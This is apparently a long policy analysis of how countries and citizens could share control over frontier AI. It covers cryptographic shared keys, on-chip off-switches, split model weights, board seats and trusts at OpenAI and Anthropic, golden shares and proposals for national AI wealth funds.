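A government can seize a data centre on its own land, but most of the leader's machines will probably be in the leader's country. Shared keys would let other countries stop those machines without sending in police or asking a court. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could use them to resist if the United States tried to nationalise the AGI company in his proposal or take its investors' property.

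### Data centres that stop when the messages stop

In Bostrom's scheme, M countries each hold a cryptographic key, a secret number used to sign digital messages so that nobody else can forge them. Each country regularly sends a signed message to the company's American data centres, which keep running only while messages arrive from at least N countries, so the United States couldn't keep them on by blocking the messages.

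Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres need messages from four of them to keep running. If five countries refuse, the other four can still keep the system running, but a sixth refusal stops it. In general, with M keyholders and N required messages, stopping the system takes M − N + 1 refusals. Six out of nine is two-thirds, the fraction in Bostrom's example.

N is also the number of countries the leader has to keep satisfied. Suppose the United States owes each of the nine countries $50 billion a year. If N is 4, it could pay four of them, cheat the other five and save $250 billion annually, as long as the four cared only about their own money. A higher N protects more countries but makes accidents more likely. The last column of the table assumes that messages are due daily and that each country independently misses 1% of them.

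| Messages needed (N), with nine keys | Countries needed to stop the system | Countries the leader can cheat without a shutdown | Average time between accidental shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | Over 30 million years |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 34 years |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 10 months |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 12 days |

Real accidents would be more common than this, because a network failure or a bug in shared software could block messages from several countries at once. A high N also makes blackmail easier. If the system needs all nine messages, any one country can demand money or other concessions for sending its own. No choice of N prevents both cheating by the leader and blackmail by a small group.

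A working switch makes voiding a claim riskier for the leader, which could lose everything the locked data centres produce. That loss grows with the AI economy. But a shutdown doesn't pay anyone, and the countries that caused it would lose their own dividends and perhaps AI services they relied on, so the leader might doubt that they would go through with it.

### Building the lock into the chip

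If the check on messages were ordinary software, the Americans running the data centre could remove it. Cutting the electricity isn't a good substitute. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that even American officials couldn't lawfully cut the power to a dangerous AI system quickly. In two recent cases, on-site generators or batteries kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

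The lock would be much harder to remove if it were part of the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip. Each block has a usage allowance of zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs the number and returns it as a licence, which works only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops a small but essential part of the chip from working.

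A chip could have 10,000 of these blocks with about 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the chip. Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can issue a licence, which would build Bostrom's shared keys into the hardware.

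*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related design that seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules on its use. The chip's owner alone or a group of states could set those rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring all the major states involved to sign each change to the rules. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would then lock unless they had received a new one. If the states couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so no single state could make everyone's chips lock by refusing to sign.

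With only three states, two could still join forces against the third. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome such leverage to make states share AI's benefits more fairly. Claim-holders could also use it to press any other demand.

All these designs depend on who has the keys. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how to govern AI agents, treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the real authority. The countries sharing control would also need to know that the manufacturer hadn't left itself a secret way in. Aarne and Petrie propose examining a random sample of finished chips. Testing one in a thousand would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips.

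### Splitting the key to a model

Countries could also encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among several holders. The standard method for dividing a key is Shamir's secret sharing.

If the key is the number 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it, a designer can draw the line y = 7 + 3x, which has a height of 7 where x is zero. The first country gets the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two countries can draw the line through their points and find its height at zero. One country alone can't, because countless lines pass through a single point. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic based on remainders, so that one point reveals nothing about the key. To require three holders, the designer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds need more complicated curves.

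The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree to unlock them, the same number his voting rules require for major decisions. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* names Shamir's method as one way to do this. The model could still be recovered if up to three founders lost their parts. The split is also harder to bypass than the voting rules, because a country that ignored a vote would still have to guess the missing key.

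This protection is strongest before anyone has used the model. Ordinarily, a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone with enough access to the computer could then copy them. Changing the key afterwards wouldn't affect the copy. Sealed chips might keep the weights hidden during use, but Aarne and Petrie point out that someone might need to compromise only one device to steal a model, compared with many to train a large one secretly.

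The holders could keep more control if the model needed their cooperation every time it ran. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes giving each party a different part of the weights, or computing on data that stays encrypted throughout. *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for jointly adapting AI models to private data, uses encrypted computation with a shared key, which the participants create without assembling the secret part in one place. Decrypting a result requires a set number of participants, and a smaller group learns nothing. But encrypted computation is far slower than ordinary computation, so running a frontier model this way would be very expensive.

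### Switches for founders and citizens

In MacAskill's plan, the leaders of all nine founding countries would also have access to the shutdown switches, including those in American data centres. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one country could use them alone. If so, New Zealand could halt the whole project.

MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States owned 60% and the other eight founders 5% each, any one of the eight could destroy 5% of the chips, and all eight together could destroy 40%. That limits blackmail and accidents, but it leaves the United States with most of the computing power. The founders also couldn't restore destroyed chips after settling a dispute.

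*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares redistribution schemes. In the most extreme, each person would own some valuable machines and a device that could redirect, shut down or even destroy them. Industrial workers could strike because employers needed their labour. If robots did all the work, citizens could switch off their machines instead.

If 100 million people owned equal shares of the machines, no single owner could blackmail anyone. But switching off a tenth of the machines would take 10 million people, and the government could arrest the organisers or pay people not to join in. Trammell and Ho present the idea mainly to show how far direct control could go, and they warn that building destruction devices into critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. They also think people might not need such power to be looked after, since developed countries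 already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

### How a leader could outgrow the lock

A leader that can make its own chips could build new ones without locks. Aarne and Petrie think this would take long enough for other states to react, and they note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. The leader's suppliers could therefore refuse to help replace the locked chips, but that threat would stop working once the leader had enough unlocked ones.

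The locked chips would also matter less as the leader added unlocked ones, much as a fixed deposit of chips does. If half of the leader's computing power is locked today and the total doubles every year with unlocked chips, the locked part falls to about 6% after three years, and a shutdown would barely matter. Better algorithms would make this worse, because they would let the leader do more with its unlocked chips.

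The leader could also build some of its capacity in secret. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous AI requires less computing power, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail. They cite a search by the research group Epoch AI, which focused on large sites and located facilities with only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

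### Theft, accidents and the rush to act first

With nine keys and a threshold of four, the leader could defeat a shutdown by stealing one key if six countries withheld their messages and three kept sending them. Petrie also notes that if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never work again. Backups in several places reduce that risk but give thieves more places to steal from. Licences that last several days would allow time to repair a broken connection, but they would also give the leader that long to copy its model before the chips stopped.

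A less drastic switch would do less harm if someone used it by mistake. Chips could fall back to basic rules that let hospitals and businesses run approved models but stop the leader from developing new ones. Aarne and Petrie like this idea but think it would be very difficult to include in early versions.

Their greater worry is that one state will secretly break the locks on its own chips and then refuse to renew everyone else's. It would be the only state with unrestricted AI, and even the suspicion of such a plan could push others into drastic action. They model two blocs that have agreed to restrain their AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning a race is worth W, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe, and the bloc that cheats first otherwise wins with probability p, neither gains by cheating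 as long as:

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 (W) and d is 10%, the agreement holds while the cheat's chance of winning (p) is below 74%. If W is 2, the limit falls to 56%. Locks can raise p, because the honest side's chips stay locked after the cheat has escaped theirs. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement may be more stable if it only lets each side check the other's behaviour and leaves both free to respond.

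Shared keys could also push both sides to act early, even if nobody has cheated. If the key-holders expect the leader to have enough unlocked chips within a year, their keys give them the most leverage now, so they may shut the system down early to get better terms. The leader can foresee this and has a reason to copy its models and stockpile chips first. The key-holders are in much the same position as Fearon's declining state, which attacks because it expects to be weaker later.

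### How close the hardware is

Much of this hardware doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through its computing hardware. It grades shared cryptographic control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four grades. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a key-holder fails to respond. Off-switches inside chips are graded one level higher, as plausible but still in need of research. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. If the firms had started when the paper was published in April 2026, the controls would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

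Some of the technology needed is already on sale. The H100 can verify that its basic software is genuine and prove this to an outsider, and Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how AI chips could require licences, each valid for a fixed amount of computation. When a licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down. But products designed for ordinary customers may not withstand a government that has the chips in its own buildings and years to try to defeat their protections.

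Official efforts have mostly had aims other than shared control, though ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned Aarne and Petrie's study, which covers control shared between states. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that would give the government up to a year to require exported chips to have some means of revealing illegal diversion. Congress was considering the act for the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", while Nvidia's representatives privately told a congressman that the company could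 meet them. The act covers chips that leave the United States, so it would help Washington monitor other countries' computing power but give those countries no control over American data centres.

Each shutdown switch that politicians have discussed would also belong to one government. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes an American bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Britain rejected a switch in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Giving Britain a key to American data centres would partly answer that objection,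 but Washington would have to agree to it.

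## Board seats and control of the AI systems themselves

Much of the hardware for shared keys doesn't exist yet, but a developer could give an outsider a board seat this year. A board can dismiss the chief executive, approve the budget and set the company's direction, so a seat might bring influence over the AI systems as well as the profits. The amount of influence depends largely on who knows what is happening inside the company.

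### The right to decide and the power to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A board can overrule its executives, but if it knows much less than they do and broadly shares their aims, it does better to approve their proposals than to guess.

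In their model, a principal (here, the board) and an agent (the executives) each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. Suppose the board learns enough to judge 10% of the time and the executives 90% of the time. The board picks its own favourite project in 10% of cases. In another 81% (0.9 × 0.9), only the executives know enough, and the board approves whatever they suggest. In the last 9%, neither knows enough and no project goes ahead. The board has formal authority over every project but chooses only about one in nine of those that go ahead.

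Executives gain real authority when the board has too much to oversee, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors have to agree before intervening. Oversight is also weaker when its benefits are shared among several owners. If ten funds each own 10% of a developer, and a technical audit would cost $20 million and be worth $100 million to them in total, a fund that paid for the audit alone would spend $20 million for a $10 million benefit, so no fund will do it unless they share the cost.

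In the model, executives whom the board can overrule volunteer information only when the board's favourite project would suit them well enough. If they have a 90% chance of finding their own favourite project, they stay silent unless the board's choice would give them more than 90% of the benefit they would get from their own. Executives who can't be overruled have more reason to talk, because the board may suggest something useful when they have no ideas. A rival state with a veto might therefore learn less than one that could only listen. The model leaves out leaks, which would make executives wary of telling either state anything.

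### What the holder of each right can do

American companies can give outsiders several kinds of formal authority. The table describes the usual position in Delaware, where many of them are incorporated.

| Right | What its holder can do | What its holder can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Director's seat | Vote at board meetings, question executives, inspect company records | Give orders to staff or commit the company |
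| Observer's seat | Attend meetings and read papers, as far as a contract allows | Vote |
| Trust that elects directors | Choose directors and usually remove them | Run the company or dictate how directors vote |
| Golden share | Refuse consent to actions on an agreed list | Start anything, or block actions that aren't on the list |

A director chosen by a foreign fund still has a legal duty to the company and its shareholders as a whole. If the fund wants larger dividends and the director believes the company needs the money for safety research, the director is supposed to vote against the fund's wishes.

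Outsiders who own no shares could also sit on the board. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests creating a council of experts and members of the public and giving it a board seat, like the seats German companies reserve for workers. It also suggests giving an outside organisation a golden share, to be used as an emergency brake if the company violated its mission in specified ways.

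### The OpenAI board that could not dismiss its chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had much more power than a minority board seat gives. They governed the nonprofit that controlled the whole organisation, and no investor could outvote them. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that they dismissed Altman on 17 November, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

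OpenAI's directors had the right to remove Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had invested billions of dollars, so it had more real authority than the directors in the four days before Altman returned. It then received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

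An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to fears about safety. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had published evidence of a dangerous model. But employees have their own interests, and many at OpenAI expected to sell shares at a high price. The Collective Intelligence Project favours giving workers more say, and cites the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks, whose employees' shares carry ten times the usual number of votes. It also warns that employees may not act in the public interest when a few of them could make a lot of money.

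### What the OpenAI Foundation can do now

Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned 26% of the commercial company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The owners of the other 74% therefore have a claim to most of the profits but can't choose the board.

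The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. That is a stronger power than an ordinary director has, because the committee can use it without dismissing anyone. Normally, though, an internal group assesses each model and Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release, so the committee has to learn of a problem and step in to halt a release.

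Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. As a foundation director, he can help remove commercial directors, so he has a stronger position than most observers.

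None of this gives a foreign state or fund a right of its own. The foundation chooses the directors, and an American state official made the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI could also ask to change the terms. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if the company did so to make its shares easier to sell to the public.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of overseers, chooses most of the company's directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh a public mission and the interests of affected people alongside profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how a special class of shares, class T, gave the trustees power to elect a growing number of directors. They now elect four of the seven. According to Anthropic,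 the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and the class T share has no claim on its profits.

Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the seven founders' single class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, no matter how many new shares the company issues or how many of their own shares the founders give away. Even a fund that owned a fifth of all class A shares would have only about 10% of the general vote and couldn't elect a single director. If the founders can't agree on how to vote, their class F votes are split in the same proportions as the class A votes.

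Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Anthropic, which *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts at 14.6% and 13.4%, but their class N shares carry no general vote. Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that set out when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner finds no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic, but a threat to withhold chips could matter more than a vote.

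The trust's majority of four seats includes one, held by a "designated" director, that it does not fully control. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and send the question to a vote of employees. The trust can therefore fill only three seats freely, the same number as the founders. This helps explain Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. One founder, Daniela Amodei, also sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for companies controlled by a single shareholder, here the trust.

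The trust can also lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), an online writer, found that the trust had filled only three of its four seats in October, leaving the board with six directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken any tie between the trust's three directors and the other three.

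The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In October they included Ben Bernanke, who once chaired the Federal Reserve, and the head of a national security think tank. Each seems well qualified, but no foreign government, poorer country or public fund has a right to choose a trustee.

It is harder to establish who can change the trust. When the trust elected only one of five directors, The Information reported that an unspecified supermajority of shareholders could modify the trust. Fortune wrote in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end it. The charter that loops examined let shareholders convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed, so any power to override the trustees had to come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang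 wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) likewise said the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. By the time of the share sale in November, Stokel-Walker reported only that changes to the structure needed substantial agreement from several parties.

A right to elect directors is safer if the people it restrains can't cancel it. The ideal rule for an outside claim-holder would require its consent to any change, as the old charter did for the trust's share. The founders' votes will lapse 90 days after fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds their share. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This makes a hostile takeover harder but would also delay outsiders who wanted to replace the directors. The trust would still elect a majority of the board.

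### A veto over a steel company

A golden share avoids the problem of being outvoted. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. The share carries no claim on profits, but it lets the president veto a short list of actions, including moving the head office from Pittsburgh and moving production or jobs out of the country. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected and invoked its powers under the share.

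In *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes such stakes, counts the U.S. Steel share as the first of more than a dozen that the Trump administration has taken in companies. The share is a useful precedent because it overrode the wishes of the company's managers. But a steel plant's impending closure is easy to see, and the government can send inspectors to check that the plant is still running. Changes to an AI model are harder to detect, because a developer can make them without moving a machine or dismissing a worker, and two versions may look the same to most users. The U.S. government also controls the police and the courts, whereas a foreign holder would have to ask an American court to enforce its veto.

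### From a board vote to a model's behaviour

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces control of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from the shareholders and the trust to the board, and then to the executives and staff. Anthropic expressly states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors, but they don't approve changes to the model.

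Suppose a fund for poorer countries has one of seven seats on a developer's board. The developer has promised those countries equal access to its models, but its executives now want the newest model to give American customers better answers.

| Step | Who has real authority | What the fund's director can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts the question to the board | Chair and chief executive | Ask for a discussion, if the director knows about the plan |
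| The board votes | Any four directors | Cast one vote in seven |
| Executives turn the decision into orders | Chief executive | Ask for a report at the next meeting |
| Staff rewrite the model's specification | Researchers and policy staff | Read the new text, if the company provides it |
| Engineers retrain and test the model | People with access to the weights and computing power | Very little without technical help |
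| The company releases the model | Chief executive or a deputy | Object, probably after the event |

The specification is a written description of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Changing the text affects the model only if engineers turn it into examples and scores for training, and they may do this badly or leave something out. A director who reads only the specification could approve "equal access for all countries" without learning that the training examples came almost entirely from American customers.

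The fund loses its legal power at the second step, when four other directors can outvote it. In practice it may lose its influence earlier, at the first step, because executives can treat the change as routine and never bring it to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

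A majority of directors who wanted equal access could order it, dismiss a chief executive who refused and appoint another. They would still need engineers who could do the work and someone independent to check it. Someone can change a chatbot's behaviour by editing its instructions, without retraining the model or winning a vote, and even the executives may not know. In May 2025 xAI blamed an unauthorised edit of this kind for replies from its chatbot, Grok, about "white genocide" in South Africa that had nothing to do with users' questions.

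### Less time to object

Many boards meet about once every three months. A year-long research project spans several meetings, which gives a worried director time to request documents, hire an expert and find allies. If AI did the same work ten times faster, the project would take about five weeks, and the chance of a scheduled meeting falling within it would be only 40%. If it took one week, the chance would be 8%. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, so directors of frontier developers may face projects that finish between board meetings sooner than directors elsewhere.

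Acting on a late objection also costs more. Aghion and Tirole describe an agent who can start a project without permission and a principal who can stop it afterwards at a cost. The principal then intervenes only when the project is bad enough to justify that cost. Suppose cancelling a new model would cost a developer $200 million before it signs contracts with customers and $5 billion afterwards. A director who can show that the model will do the company $1 billion of damage should win the argument for cancelling it before the company signs the contracts, but not afterwards. If the company has published the weights, nobody can reverse the release.

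Faster meetings would help only if directors could understand what they were voting on. On Monday, an executive might send them 2,000 pages written by an AI system and ask for a decision on Tuesday. The directors could use AI to read the pages, but if the developer also supplied that AI, they would be relying on the company to check itself.

### What a seat is still worth

A minority board seat lets its holder see budgets, plans for data centres and reports from safety staff. The director may notice, for example, that spending on a secret project has tripled. Belfield expected allies inside a joint AI project to gain the same kind of warning. But directors generally have to keep company secrets, so one who learned that the developer planned to cut off poorer countries might not be free to warn those countries' governments.

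Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the US government board seats at AI developers as part of a public wealth fund. A government with seats at several developers could compare what each told it. The American Action Forum objects that such directors would manage the whole industry instead of making each firm compete. That would hurt customers if it kept prices high, though some coordination could be useful if the companies were cutting safety tests to beat each other.

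Shareholders of a listed Delaware public benefit corporation can also sue over its duty to balance profit with its mission if together they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, which even a small country could afford. Winning is much harder, because the directors' decision generally stands if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. The mission's intended beneficiaries can't sue merely because they were promised a benefit. 凤凰网 notes that the same legal form protects directors from angry investors when they put safety ahead of profit. It also gives directors similar freedom to reject a claim-holder's view of what the mission requires.

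Delaware's courts can hear urgent cases within weeks, and an order to stop would bind the company's executives. Such an order is valuable while the executives still fear the court. It would be less useful if a government had ordered the company to go ahead, or if the change took effect before the hearing.

The best argument for a board seat may be that it gives other people a lawful reason to resist executives who ignore a valid board vote. Engineers can refuse to carry out the executives' orders, banks can refuse to release money and foreign governments can refuse to recognise the result. A minority director can't win a vote alone but can record an objection and show that the company broke its own rules. The OpenAI dispute suggests that staff can decide who runs a company by refusing to cooperate, although in that case they acted against the board.

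The power employees have when they threaten to resign depends on the company needing them. If AI systems had been able to do most of their work in 2023, OpenAI's directors could have accepted 700 resignations and carried on. A chief executive defying the board could have done the same. As AI does more of the work, practical control shifts from people who can refuse instructions to whoever can instruct the AI, unless the AI refuses illegal orders.

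### Turning a seat into operational control

The simplest improvement is a right to advance notice, with a delay before the company can act. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to tell the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust's directors could try to stop those actions. A claim-holder could ask for 30 days' notice before any large training run, change to the specification or transfer of weights. The delay would have to apply even to urgent matters, because executives could otherwise avoid it by calling any action urgent.

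The other directors can outvote one who has only a right to notice, so the claim-holder also needs a veto, like the one in U.S. Steel, over those few actions. The list of actions has to be precise. An inspector can check a rule such as "no transfer of the weights outside these five data centres", but "no harmful changes to the model" could lead to arguments about every update.

The claim-holder would then need its own engineers inside the company, with access to training records and the right to test models before release. They could compute a fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers. They would also have to check the instructions and software used with the weights, since the Grok edit would have left the weights' fingerprint unchanged.

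The company could enforce the veto without a court by setting up its systems so that a new model won't load until the claim-holder's engineer approves it with a key. This would add a technical lock to the board seat, and like the locks described earlier, it would fail if the developer could run a copy elsewhere. It would also only let the claim-holder block models. A fund could block a version that favoured American customers, but it couldn't make the company build a better one for Kenya. To build one itself, the fund would need its own copy of the weights, enough chips to run them and people who knew how to train them, and few leaders would hand over all of that in return for a minority investment.

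## National AI wealth funds

A foreign fund needs a willing seller to acquire part of a frontier developer, but the developer's home government can pass a law to take a stake. In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all took up the idea of giving Americans a public stake in AI companies. The proposals range from a gift of 5% of one company to a compulsory transfer of half of every large AI company in the country.

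### From cash to capital

Trammell and Ho arrange proposals for sharing AI's gains by how much control citizens get over capital, meaning the companies, machines and other assets that produce the income. Their most extreme scheme gives citizens switches for their own machines.

| Scheme | Who owns the capital | What citizens can do | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Private owners | Hope that the owners keep giving | Nobody proposes relying on it |
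| Universal basic income | Private owners | Elect politicians who tax and regulate companies | Elon Musk's idea of federal cheques for all |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Also elect politicians who oversee the state's shares | OpenAI's fund and the Sanders bill |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Vote and collect dividends as shareholders | Capital accounts, which Anthropic supports |
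| Universal basic capital with switches | Each citizen | Also redirect or stop their own machines | None |

A basic income depends on the government's ability to tax. If a developer moved abroad, Americans might lose the tax revenue, but a state fund that owned shares in the developer would still receive dividends and could still vote. Giving the shares directly to citizens lets them receive dividends and vote without relying on the state. Trammell and Ho accept that this doesn't always increase citizens' influence, because a state fund that votes all its shares together may sway a company more than millions of people with a few shares each.

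Citizens could also use a cash income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide capital anyway. People may save too little or invest badly, widespread ownership may protect everyone from a few owners with too much power, and a large fund can invest more cheaply and buy into private companies that small savers can't. The main worry about a basic income is that the state may stop paying it once it no longer needs people's labour. A state fund only partly addresses this worry, because a government that would cancel a basic income could also cancel a dividend.

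### OpenAI's fund and the 5% offer

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper in April 2026. Under the terms quoted by Futurism, governments and AI companies would work out how to provide the fund's first assets, and the fund would invest in AI developers and firms that use AI. It could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper doesn't settle who would pay for the fund, and OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "early and exploratory". In August, OpenAI awarded grants to 14 outside projects to develop these and related ideas (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

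On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5% of the company. The government would pay nothing for the shares and would hold them through a new public fund, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wants every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) reports that OpenAI had first approached the White House more than a year earlier, and that Trump told reporters in June that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing".

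Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and mentioned another option of putting the shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. That would be closer to universal basic capital, although it would leave out adults unless Congress changed the accounts. Trump also named Anthropic and xAI as possible partners. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out, although the company has supported public capital accounts in principle.

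Axios expects a deal to need an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a late-August briefing for legislators, found that nobody had published any details as of July. No agreement appears to have followed by December, so the 5% stake is still an offer.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax that companies must pay in newly issued shares, until the fund owns 50% of each class. The small company described earlier, whose founders have 20 shares with ten votes each and whose investors have 80 shares with one vote each, would issue the fund 20 new ten-vote shares and 80 new one-vote shares. The fund would then be entitled to half of the profits and cast 280 of the 560 votes,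 and the founders' share of the votes would fall from 71% to 36%. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

The rule for each class of shares matters most at companies whose founders have special shares. Read literally, it would require Anthropic to create a second share of class F, which carries the founders' votes, and a second share of class T, which elects most of the board, and give both to the fund.

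Whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. This would keep the public's percentage from shrinking, but it would make raising money expensive. If a company worth $1 trillion raised $100 billion from new investors, it would also have to give the fund $100 billion of new shares. The fund's holding would grow from $500 billion to $550 billion, and the other existing owners' holdings would fall from $500 billion to $450 billion.

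The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so Alphabet would have to split Google DeepMind from its other operations in that time. A developer that moved abroad would still be taxed if it kept its senior managers and at least a quarter of its staff, assets or income in the United States. A company that underpaid would face a penalty based on a 60% transfer.

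A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. These directors would have more freedom than ordinary directors to put worker welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit, because shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The bill also requires the commission to publish its votes at least every three months.

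Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1000 a month* (2026) objects that the bill seizes private property and creates a new system of regulation. Sanders replies that AI models are built on humanity's collective knowledge and creative work, so the public should share in the wealth they produce. That is a reasonable argument for sharing, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 50%, or why only Americans should receive the money when people worldwide wrote the training data.

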